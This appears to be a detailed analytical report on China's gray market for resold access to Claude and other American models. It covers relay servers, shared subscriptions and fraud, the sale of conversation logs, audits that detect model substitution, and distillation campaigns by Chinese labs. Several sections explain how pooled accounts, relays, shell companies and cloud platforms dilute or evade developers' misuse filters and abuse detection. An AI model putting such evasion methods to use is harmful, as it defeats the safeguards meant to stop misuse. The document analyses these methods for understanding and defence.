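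Almost no one runs the whole resale chain. In a ZDNet Korea column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, 안 (2026) says some suppliers reuse email addresses and identity details they collected in earlier cryptocurrency or online-shopping businesses. Separate providers replace banned accounts within 24 hours.

Qian's evidence is informal, but the security company Team Cymru found the same division of labour using a different method. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* that the most common program for running these relay servers has 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell access to AI models through relays, seven sell internet connections that appear to come from ordinary homes, and two sell accounts.

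### How many resellers are there?

Six of the roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian District sell access to Claude and other American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* (October 2026). The article also reports one seller's estimate that there are thousands to tens of thousands of resellers.

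Team Cymru instead counted relay servers. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data, and the total later passed 80,000. This is much better evidence than a seller's guess, but it doesn't show how many businesses there are, because one reseller can run many relays and some relays may not belong to resellers at all. Qian found that some Chinese developers had built their own to keep strangers from reading their work.

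The count probably misses some resellers too. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post about a separate investigation of the market, reports that resellers mostly use two other programs, both legitimate products for spreading requests across accounts. If both investigations are right, either Team Cymru's method was best at finding one kind of relay or the investigations covered different parts of the market.

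Just over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays in the United States, or about 13 per relay. An address can represent one person or a whole office, but these relays look more like small businesses than large companies.

Traffic volumes reveal little about what the customers were doing. Seventeen of the relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru noted that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't confirm distillation because it couldn't see the prompts or answers. Ordinary programming could also produce a lopsided ratio, because a coding tool repeatedly sends the model large parts of a project and may get back only a few changed lines.

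### Why the market survives bans

When an operator disappears, its suppliers still have accounts to sell and its customers still want Claude. Public lists rank the better-known transfer stations by current price and reliability, so customers can quickly find a new one.

Individual operators are hard to stop too, because they use networks of accounts, which Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". Losing one account, or even access through one cloud platform, doesn't stop the service.

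Hosting companies aren't an obvious weak point either. Team Cymru found the relays on 457 networks, and no provider hosted more than about 11% of them.

Chinese law may contribute to this fragmentation. Transfer stations generally skip the registration that China requires for public AI services. Qian reports that the authorities leave most small stations alone but that the risk of enforcement rises with size. That gives operators a reason to stay small, and a market of many small operators is harder for Anthropic to shut down than one dominated by a few.

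The market's reliance on shared software is more of a weakness. New operators can start cheaply by copying a public program, but thousands of servers running the same program are easier to recognise. Team Cymru has given the addresses it found to the affected AI companies. Operators can move to new addresses, but they would have to move again after each new scan.

Under its regional policy, Anthropic has no agreement to offer businesses that want to sell its models in China, so a reseller who wanted to operate legitimately would have to close. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, nevertheless suggests that businesses wanting to offer American models in China should reach a legitimate agreement with Anthropic.

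### How can access cost so little?

Transfer stations usually charge about 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic. At the exchange rate Shen's purchase implies, that is about 15 cents, or 85% off. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. One online forum user claimed to have found a 93% discount, according to IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens*.

**Shared subscriptions** are the best-supported explanation. Heavy use costs far less through a flat-price Max subscription than through the API. Resellers divide one subscription among dozens of customers and give each an hourly limit. Evidence for this comes from Qian's sources and from the program on most of Team Cymru's relays, the latest version of which includes a function that turns subscriptions into API access.

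The LessWrong commenter estimated that a $200 subscription yields $4,000 worth of tokens. We can use this estimate to check whether sharing alone could explain the discounts.

| Reseller's price, as a share of the official one | Income if customers use the whole allowance | Share of the allowance it must sell to recover $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1,200 | 17% |
| 15% | $600 | 33% |
| 10% | $400 | 50% |
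| 5% | $200 | 100% |

A reseller charging 15% of the official price could leave most of the allowance unsold and still cover the subscription, but one charging 5% could never make a profit. The calculation leaves out servers, staff and the cost of getting the account, and it assumes that the account lasts all month. If Anthropic banned the account halfway through, a reseller charging 10% would have to sell everything up to that point to recover the $200. The calculation also relies on one commenter's estimate, so the actual break-even price could be quite different. Still, it suggests that sharing could explain most of the usual discounts without any theft or sale of data.

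**Promotional credits** are a smaller source. Qian reports that suppliers register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free usage Anthropic gives new API customers. At 10% to 15% of the official price, a reseller could sell that credit for 50 to 75 cents. That would be profitable if the only cost were a 26-cent text message to an American number, but not if the account needed a $10 identity check. Team Cymru and Willison also mention the abuse of free offers, so it probably happens. Qian also lists unused quota from other people's accounts and discounts meant for companies and universities, but the evidence for these is mainly online discussion.

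**Fraud** can bring the reseller's cost close to zero. Some suppliers pay with stolen cards. Others use the tokens and then get the bank to reverse their card payment. Willison also describes resellers sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, so that those companies pay the bill. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 threat report that relay services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. In one hacking case in the same report, a criminal used a stolen key for about three weeks.

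Anthropic can see failed payments and complaints from the owners of stolen keys, so its statement that fraud happens is good evidence. Nobody has shown how much of the resale market depends on fraud. Qian couldn't establish the share, and the forum participants who raised the subject offered no evidence of how common it was.

Researchers who tested resold services have found that some sellers also save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Others bill for more tokens than they should, sometimes by accident. Developers normally charge much less for text the model has recently processed, but the lower price doesn't apply if the next request goes through a different account. A customer who pays 15% of the official price per token but is billed for three times as many tokens pays 45% of what the work should cost at the official price, so the real discount is 55%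 instead of 85%.

### Do resellers sell their customers' conversations?

A relay forwards every prompt and answer, so its operator can keep copies. Records from coding tools are especially useful for training another model because they contain real problems, the surrounding code, the steps the model took and often a sign of whether the solution worked.

Several Chinese developers have said publicly that cheap access only serves to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. Qian argues that prices of 10% or even 5% of the official rate depend on this income. The table above supports that argument at 5%, where a shared subscription leaves no margin, but only weakly at 10%. Fraud could also explain the lowest prices, so a very cheap offer doesn't prove that the seller is trading in logs.

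In May, Qian could not verify whether operators were systematically collecting and selling logs. Collections of Claude's reasoning were circulating on a public site for AI datasets, but their source was unclear, so they may not have come from resellers.

Anthropic supplied stronger evidence in September, when it reported that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Intermediaries that people used to reach Claude had recorded the conversations and sold them. Anthropic also wrote that relay operators often save exchanges without their customers' knowledge or consent.

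안 concludes that Anthropic has now produced the evidence that was missing in May, and that sellers make up their losses on tokens by selling data. 안 discloses a business partnership with MiniMax, one of the companies the report accuses, so accepting Anthropic's account doesn't serve that partner's interest. The first claim seems right, because some logs have been sold if Anthropic's account is accurate. The second goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic didn't name the vendors, say what SenseTime paid or show how many resellers sell logs. Anthropic also has an interest in making people afraid to use resellers. Systematic sales across the market are still unconfirmed.

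Changes in resale prices may eventually help show how resellers fund their discounts. Claude now gives users only a summary of its reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. If resellers fund the discounts by selling logs of users' conversations, they should have to raise prices as the logs lose value. If prices stay the same, the discounts are more likely to come from shared subscriptions or fraud. Anthropic's bans also affect prices, so anyone testing this would need to track how long accounts last as well.

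Using a relay puts customers' data at risk, however common the trade is. A programmer who sends an employer's code through one gives it to a stranger, and Chinese developers have warned that leaked conversations could be used for targeted fraud or blackmail.

### How pooling dilutes suspicious behaviour

Pooling also makes it harder for a developer to notice dangerous customers. Suppose a reseller has 100 customers who each send 100 requests a day. Ten of one customer's requests are suspicious, and the other 99 customers send none. The reseller spreads all 10,000 requests evenly over 20 accounts.

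| | Requests a day | Suspicious requests a day | Suspicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, with an account of their own | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Each of the 20 pooled accounts | 500 | 0.5 on average | 0.1% |

The same ten requests reach the developer either way, but the share on any one account is 100 times smaller.

When suspicious requests make up only 0.1% of a pooled account's traffic, they can be hard to tell apart from the filter's false flags. If the filter wrongly flags one innocent request in 1,000, each pooled account gets about one false flag and one real flag every two days. If the customer had their own account, it would get ten real flags a day and a false one about every 11 days.

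A rule based on the number of flags has the same problem. If a developer reviewed any account with five flagged requests in a day, the customer's own account would trigger a review on the first day. If each request went to a random account in the pool instead, any of the 20 accounts would reach five real flags in a day only about once every two years.

Adding up flags over a longer period works better. If the limit were ten flags in total, the real flags alone would bring each pooled account to it after about 20 days. But the operator may have replaced the account by then. If the developer bans all 20 accounts, it cuts off 99 customers who did nothing suspicious apart from buying resold access, while the one it wanted to stop continues on the reseller's next set of accounts, with no flags on record.

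The developer's warnings also fail to reach the customer, because Anthropic sends them to the account and the operator receives them. The operator could find out which customer sent the request, since the common relay software bills each user separately and has a feature for inspecting prompts. Resellers who want to protect their pool of accounts therefore have some reason to drop customers who get accounts banned. The prompt-inspection feature would be just as useful for collecting logs, and Markovic doesn't report how operators use it.

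Despite pooling, a developer can still compare the text of requests across accounts, and ten requests about the same unusual project might stand out whichever accounts they come from. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across conversations, once exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Spam is repetitive, so it is one of the easier things to find this way. The divided attacks that Qian warns about would be much less visible.

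The developer may also be able to recognise the pool itself from shared payment details or the timing patterns that Khilar studied. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious relay accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together instead of banning them one by one. This can remove a pool faster, but it doesn't show which of the reseller's customers sent the ten requests.

### What filters can and can't catch

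The model's refusals, and automatic filters that examine each request, work the same way whoever is asking. An API request normally includes the conversation so far, so a filter can often check the earlier messages even if they came through other accounts.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The blocked request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used an arrangement under which the content of requests isn't stored. The platform's developers also used accounts from resellers for their own work.

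Here the filter worked as intended and also gave Anthropic a lead. Anthropic then banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. The platform later sent biology questions to other developers' more permissive models, so the researchers could still get answers when Claude refused.

In another case, an account that looked like one user was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, at a state-associated laboratory. The filter didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

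Whether Claude should help with such work depends partly on who is asking and what else they have asked. With an ordinary account, Anthropic could look at the researcher's earlier conversations and perhaps their institution. The relay mixed that history with the messages of a dozen strangers. Anthropic connected the operator's logins to a group of accounts it had already banned, which helps it find the reseller, but it learned nothing about the researcher from this.

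Fraud can be even harder to recognise from a single exchange. The fake dating apps that Anthropic exposed relied on Chinese resellers for much of their access. Over two weeks in April 2026, the apps used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people. Their instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and nothing in a conversation showed that the apps advertised their matches as human or charged users to keep talking. The scale was the clearest sign that something was wrong, but an operator can hide it by spreading traffic over many disposable accounts.

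### Resold access in cyberattacks

Hackers also buy resold access. *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists generating malicious commands and writing targeted phishing messages as possible uses. It doesn't measure how often attackers use resold access in these ways.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated tools designed for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a client's system to find its weaknesses. They combined these tools with either cheap open models or models from illicit API resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks breached systems or disabled services.

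UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the tools look for systems anyone can reach over the internet and try lists of weak passwords, among other things. These methods weren't new, but attackers could now use them faster, more cheaply and for longer. A discount of 70% to 90% matters for this kind of attack because an automated tool that keeps trying uses a lot of tokens.

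A filter has trouble spotting malicious hacking requests because legitimate security testers send the same ones. Someone who asks a model to check a server for weak passwords may own the server or may be trying to break into it. A developer can give a known security company more freedom and watch a new customer more closely, but it can't do either if both send their requests through a reseller's pooled accounts.

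The NCSC's statement is good evidence that attackers use resold models, since the agency hears directly from the organisations they attack, but it doesn't include the share of attacks that relied on resold models. Attackers who run open models on their own computers have no account that a developer could ban, and trying weak passwords may not require a frontier model. Closing down resellers would therefore raise costs for some of these attackers and push others towards open models, which would hinder them only in tasks that need a more capable model.

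## Do buyers of resold access get the model they pay for?

The operator of a transfer station can save money by passing a customer's request for Claude to a cheaper model, and nothing in the text that comes back proves which model wrote it. Several research teams have bought resold access to check. In three audits published in 2026, between a quarter and nearly half of the offers tested behaved differently from the genuine model. Some of these may still have been the genuine model, which can behave differently when an intermediary changes its instructions or settings.

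### Resold access in published research

*Real Money, Fake Models* is the first systematic audit of unauthorised resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center released it in March 2026 and have since revised it.

They started with scientific papers because many authors publish their code, which often contains the address it sends requests to. Two leading conferences, ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024, had accepted 2,113 papers with public code. The team found 92 projects among them that used model APIs, and 21 of these (23%) relied on at least one unauthorised reseller. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the resellers' addresses, which led to more projects and more resellers, and repeated this until they found nothing new.

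This search found 17 resellers and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where developers restrict access. Fifteen of the 17 services gave no verifiable information about who ran them. One of these 15, set up by a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university, labelled some of its models as coming from unknown sources. Four of the 17 had closed by the time of the revision.

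The 23% applies only to projects in which the team found API use, not to all papers at the two conferences. An address in published code doesn't prove that the authors used it for their final results, but the search would also miss anyone who kept the address out of the code.

### How can anyone tell which model answered?

Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably identify it, because the reseller can instruct it to give any name. Auditors instead look for a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's behaviour that distinguishes it from other models. Fingerprints differ from watermarks, which developers deliberately add to a model's output. *AdaptPrint* (2026) separates white-box fingerprinting methods, which examine a model's internal workings, from black-box methods, which use only questions and answers. A reseller's customers can use only black-box methods.

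Zhang and colleagues used a black-box tool called LLMmap, which works roughly as follows:

1. The auditor puts a fixed set of questions to models whose identity is known, and software converts each model's answers into a list of numbers.
2. The auditor puts the same questions to the reseller and converts those answers too.
3. The software measures how far the reseller's numbers are from each known model's, and names the nearest model.

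Even a genuine model doesn't match its own reference exactly, because its answers vary. OpenAI's official GPT-5, for example, was 13.14 away from its reference. The team counted a test as failed if the nearest model was not the one advertised. If the right model was nearest but more than 1.25 times as far away as the official service, they counted it as a substantial deviation. Their collection had 60 models, and the tool would misidentify any model outside it.

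Other tools identify models by different patterns in their answers. When asked for a random number, each model gives some numbers more often than others, and when asked about obscure facts, it tends to repeat its own mistakes. A fingerprint can be less reliable than it seemed in development. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that a method based on token counts made no errors on the examples used to develop it, but recognised only half of the related models in a fresh test.

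### What three resellers delivered

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each of three popular services. This gave them 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model at one service.

Resold versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. They averaged about 37% on 1,273 medical exam questions, while the official version answered 83.82% correctly. On 571 legal questions, they scored 40 to 43 percentage points below the official version. Some other models lost much less accuracy. The service closest to the official scores averaged 2.64 points below them on tests of science and competition mathematics, while another service's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official version on the mathematics.

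In the fingerprint test, 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched the wrong model, and three more deviated substantially. The 11 failures were quite different from one another.

| What the answers matched | Endpoints | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A small open model from another company | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B at two services, GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek-Chat matched Gemma 2 9B |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at two services, GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, and GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o |
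| Another version or mode of DeepSeek | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched the non-reasoning DeepSeek-Chat at two services, and DeepSeek-Chat matched an earlier version |

The four matches with larger or newer models are hard to explain as cheating. GPT-5 officially costs five times as much as GPT-5-mini, so a reseller would lose money by supplying it in place of the smaller model. The tool may have mistaken one closely related model for another, or the service may have moved customers to a newer model without telling them.

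The tool matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B. These matches look more like fraud, but the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A small open model shouldn't score nearly that high. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size, solved only 3.33% of the problems. The tool may have named the wrong model, or the services may have sent different questions to different models.

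The evidence is more consistent for the service whose supposed GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B. Its mathematics score fell sharply, and a second test comparing its overall pattern of answers with the official model's also found a difference.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, though with a substantial deviation at one, despite very low medical and legal scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. But the three services agreed with the official version on between 49.57% and 49.65% of medical questions, and such similar results are unlikely if each business degraded the model independently. They may have shared a supplier, or something about the test requests may have caused the same fault at all three.

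The team also tested safety, using four known techniques for getting models to answer harmful requests. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful ones. The results differed in both directions:

- With one technique, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at one reseller and 0.02 at the official service. On a second set of requests, the scores were 0.05 and 0.01.
- With another, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 to 0.68 at the resellers and 0.90 at the official service. On the second set, the scores were about 0.82 and 0.95.

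The first difference is a doubling or more, but from a very low level. The second is much larger and makes the resold model look safer. Greater caution may not be the reason, since the scores also depended on whether an answer was valid, and a model that performs worse may give less useful answers to harmful requests too.

### Different behaviour is not proof of substitution

Zhang and colleagues checked their tools on six endpoints they had set up with known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that 3% rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average.

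LLMmap did much worse in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), raising false alarms on 5 of 16 genuine endpoints. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce seven or eight false alarms. Fang's team was promoting a competing tool and tested different models, so its figure may not apply to the CISPA audit. Still, it is uncertain how many of the 11 failures were real substitutions.

Honest providers of the same model also differ from each other. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared pairs of providers serving the same model and detected differences in 14 of 15 pairs. The causes were technical, such as quantisation, which means storing a model's internal numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. The buyer still gets the same model in these cases, but in a slightly altered form.

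A reseller can also replace only some requests, which the same paper calls dilution. Suppose an auditor has a test that marks some answers as unusual for the genuine model. The share of requests replaced is then approximately

share replaced = (f − g) ÷ (s − g)

where f is the share of unusual answers from the reseller, g the share from the genuine model, and s the share from the substitute. If these were 21%, 5% and 85%, the reseller would be replacing (0.21 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05), or 20% of requests. The auditor has to know which substitute the reseller uses, because s depends on it.

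Dilution with a closely related model is especially hard to detect. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a reseller that replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test detected the substitution in only 4% of simulations when the reseller replaced a quarter of the answers, and in 78% when it replaced half. A reseller that passes such a test may therefore still be substituting a cheaper model for some answers.

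### What later audits found

The CISPA audit covered only three services in a single period, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. It also left out Anthropic's models, which matter most for the trade in China, but three later audits included them.

| Audit | What it tested | Claude included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 services | No | 11 matched another model |
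| Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* | 10 services | Yes | Between 13% and 97% of "GPT-5" answers looked like GPT-5's, depending on the service |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints at 6 services | Yes | 7 differed from the genuine model |
| Wu and colleagues | 36 endpoints at 20 services | Yes | 14 differed from the official model |

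The percentages are not directly comparable, because the audits used different methods to choose services and different definitions of failure. Even so, the audits all found that the problem varies greatly between services. For example, Lin and colleagues identified 97% of the Claude Sonnet 4 answers from one service as genuine, the same share as from Anthropic's own service, but only 58% of those from another.

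Resellers may replace Claude more often than they replace other models. Fang and colleagues flagged 6 of 11 Claude endpoints, though two of those were close to the threshold, and 1 of 17 endpoints for other models. Resellers have more to gain from replacing Claude because it is expensive and Anthropic keeps banning the accounts that supply it.

The audits differ on whether paying more makes buyers more likely to get the real model. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, but with only 24 endpoints they could easily have missed a relationship. Fang and colleagues looked at seven services that each sold Claude Opus 4.6 at a lower and a higher price. The cheaper version failed at five services and the more expensive version at one. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, 7 of 10 discount services had at least one model that differed from the official version,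 compared with 2 of 10 services that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference. The results suggest that cheap access is riskier, but that paying full price doesn't guarantee the real model.

In the most recent study, from October 2026, Wu and colleagues asked each service 25 questions five times. At the worst service, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% correctly, compared with 100% at Anthropic. When they retested 35 endpoints 11 to 18 days later, seven had switched between passing and failing. Some of these had been close to the threshold, but one service's GPT-6 Astra went from slightly better than the official version to 25 points worse. In the second round it sometimes said that events from 2025 and early 2026 hadn't happened yet, so some requests may have gone to an older model.

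They also found that instructions can have a large effect on accuracy. In an early trial, the genuine Claude Opus 5 answered 6 out of 40 questions correctly when instructed to refuse questions it couldn't answer, and 20 without that instruction. A reseller that adds its own hidden instructions could therefore make the real model look like a fake.

Hidden instructions may also add to the bill. For identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developer did. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five, and that service had charged for the extra tokens. Lin and colleagues found a different kind of overcharging at one service, which billed 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

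These audits may not represent the Chinese transfer stations that charge 10% to 30% of the official price. Most prices in the CISPA audit were about 60% to 110% of the official price. Wu and colleagues tested only services with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal. If quality depends on price, the cheapest transfer stations could be considerably worse than the services audited.

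### Research on the wrong model

A paper that used a reseller may attribute its results to a model that was never tested. A safety test of Gemini 2.5 Flash could overstate how well the model resists attacks. If the reseller supplied a degraded version of Gemini, a new method compared against it would look better than it is. Researchers who repeat the work with the official model will get different results and may not know why.

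Nobody knows how many of the 187 papers have this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 resellers and didn't repeat the papers' experiments. They estimate that repeating the work would cost $115,000 to $140,000, assuming that 30% of the papers needed it. They have contacted the affected researchers but have not published a list of the papers, because most of the researchers had no reason to know of the risk at the time.

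For future papers, they recommend official access wherever it is available. Researchers who use a reseller anyway should record its address, the model version, the date and the price. They should also test the service before and periodically during the experiment, because a reseller can change its supplier at any time. Keeping the raw answers would let others check later which model probably produced them. However, comparing a reseller with the official service requires access to the official service, which a researcher in China can't easily get.

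### How much resold use reaches the developer?

Substitution also inflates sales-based estimates of ban evasion. If a reseller sells 1,000 "Claude" requests but sends 300 of them to a Chinese open model, only 700 reach Anthropic, yet an estimate based on the reseller's sales would include all 1,000. Anthropic's own figures aren't inflated this way because they include only the requests it received.

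The correction is probably smaller than the CISPA audit's 46% failure rate suggests. Six of the 24 endpoints sold DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Seven of the 18 that sold OpenAI's or Google's models failed. Four of those seven matched another model from the same developer, so the requests probably still reached a company that restricts access from China. The other three matched another company's model, and two of those were the doubtful GPT-5 cases. The audits that included Claude don't establish which models the failing services used, so they give no similar figure for Anthropic.

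When a reseller substitutes a weaker open model, a criminal customer gets less capable help, but the developer's filters and investigators never see the requests. Substitution also affects laboratories that buy logs of Claude's answers as training data, since some of the answers may have come from another model.

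## How do companies and AI laboratories in unsupported regions get access?

Unlike a hobbyist, a company that Anthropic refuses to serve can set up a subsidiary in a permitted country, sign contracts there, reimburse its engineers for subscriptions, or connect its offices through a private network. An AI laboratory that wants training data can also rent thousands of accounts. Some of these routes depend on false identities and stolen cards, but others involve real companies that pay for their access.

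### What Ant and ByteDance did

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude, ten months after Anthropic's ownership rule was supposed to stop them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarizes the main findings, which came from people familiar with the matter. Ant Financial, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its intranet, which is connected to its Singapore business. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions in 2026, though it did not provide access itself, according to five employees. The engineers logged in through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

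Anthropic would find both arrangements hard to spot. Ant's would look like a business customer in Singapore, where Anthropic offers Claude. ByteDance's would look like many unrelated individuals, because the refunds that connect them appear only in ByteDance's books.

The Insider, a Russian news site, cites the Financial Times as reporting that some companies bought access to Claude's API through Microsoft's Azure cloud in the name of Singapore entities, and that staff in mainland China then used it over internal networks.

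This reportedly broke no American or Chinese law, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. It did break Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic's main remedy is to close the accounts. The company said that it was the only frontier developer to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they are incorporated, and that it keeps updating its detection systems and works with partners to ban violators.

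Anthropic had also begun checking signs such as the time zone on a user's computer. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* describes reports that some of these checks were hidden in Claude Code and could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called the hidden code an experiment from March, meant to stop account abuse. Alibaba responded by banning its employees from using Claude Code, which suggests that some still had access despite Anthropic's own ban on Alibaba.

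Anthropic has since begun asking some organisations for their registration numbers, and its November policy explicitly covers cloud customers. These changes should help more against Ant's method than against ByteDance's, because a registration number can be used to trace a company's owners, while a personal subscription includes no information about the subscriber's employer.

### Why cloud platforms matter

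A business that buys Claude through a cloud platform may sign its contract with the platform, which checks the customer and sends the bill. Anthropic can set rules for these customers, but it needs the platform's help to identify them.

The platform may willingly accept a customer whom the developer would refuse. In June 2026 Digital Today, citing the cryptocurrency outlet Cryptopolitan, reported that ByteDance, Ant, Tencent and Meituan were all using OpenAI's models through Azure. Companies in this position don't need to deceive Microsoft. If the Singapore subsidiary of one of them then adds Claude to its Azure contract, Microsoft sees an existing customer buying one more product, and somebody has to notice that Claude's terms restrict who may own the customer. If companies this well known still get through, the most likely reason is that nobody is checking, since they would be easy to screen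 for.

Cloud platforms also spread the evidence across several companies. Suppose an operator has 300 accounts with Anthropic directly and another 300 on each of two clouds. If Anthropic bans the accounts it can see, the operator still has 600, and Anthropic may not learn that the work has continued. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Chinese laboratories use software that automatically moves requests to another route when a developer blocks one. The agencies recommend that developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their records.

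A developer's technical defences may also be weaker on a partner's platform. After a distillation campaign in July, OpenAI said it still had to give partner-hosted versions of its models the same protections as its own service, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

### Shell companies

A subsidiary's parent company is usually on record somewhere. A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, can hide who is behind it.

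The October 2026 reports that resellers sign business contracts through shell companies abroad are not independent. DT Next took the story from South Korea's Chosun, which cited The Information for parts of its reporting on the resale market.

Using an enterprise contract makes commercial sense for a reseller because it can carry more traffic before it looks unusual than it could with personal subscriptions. Developers expect a business to send many requests from one server on behalf of many people, and a relay produces the same pattern.

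Anthropic says MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, but resale is also profitable, and listing MiniMax's models might have revealed who owned the service.

### The February 2026 disclosure

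On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It said the accounts had 16 million exchanges with Claude, nearly four-fifths of them from MiniMax.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata that led to specific researchers |
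| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata, technical infrastructure, timing that matched its product roadmap |

DeepSeek, whose campaign was by far the smallest, had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A laboratory can use such grades to reward its own model during training. DeepSeek also asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

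Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

According to Anthropic, the laboratories got access through commercial resellers, including the network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

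### Why a limit on each account would miss this

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, or 22 a day if spread over a month. A programmer can easily exceed that daily figure in an afternoon, because a coding tool may call the model dozens of times during one task. A limit strict enough to catch the average account would therefore have stopped many honest customers first.

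Individual campaigns also differed widely from the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and even if that meant 999, it averaged about 3,400 exchanges per account. Campaigns that Anthropic described later varied even more.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | Under 6 |
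| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | About 26 |
| Zhipu, cleaning copied reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 | About 860 |

A daily limit on exchanges per account makes a campaign more expensive but doesn't reveal who is behind it. A limit of 100 a day would not have affected the average account in the first three campaigns, though it would have hindered Zhipu, and Alibaba at its peak. To send 3 million exchanges a day under that limit, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts, not many more than Anthropic says it used in the spring.

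### What can outsiders check?

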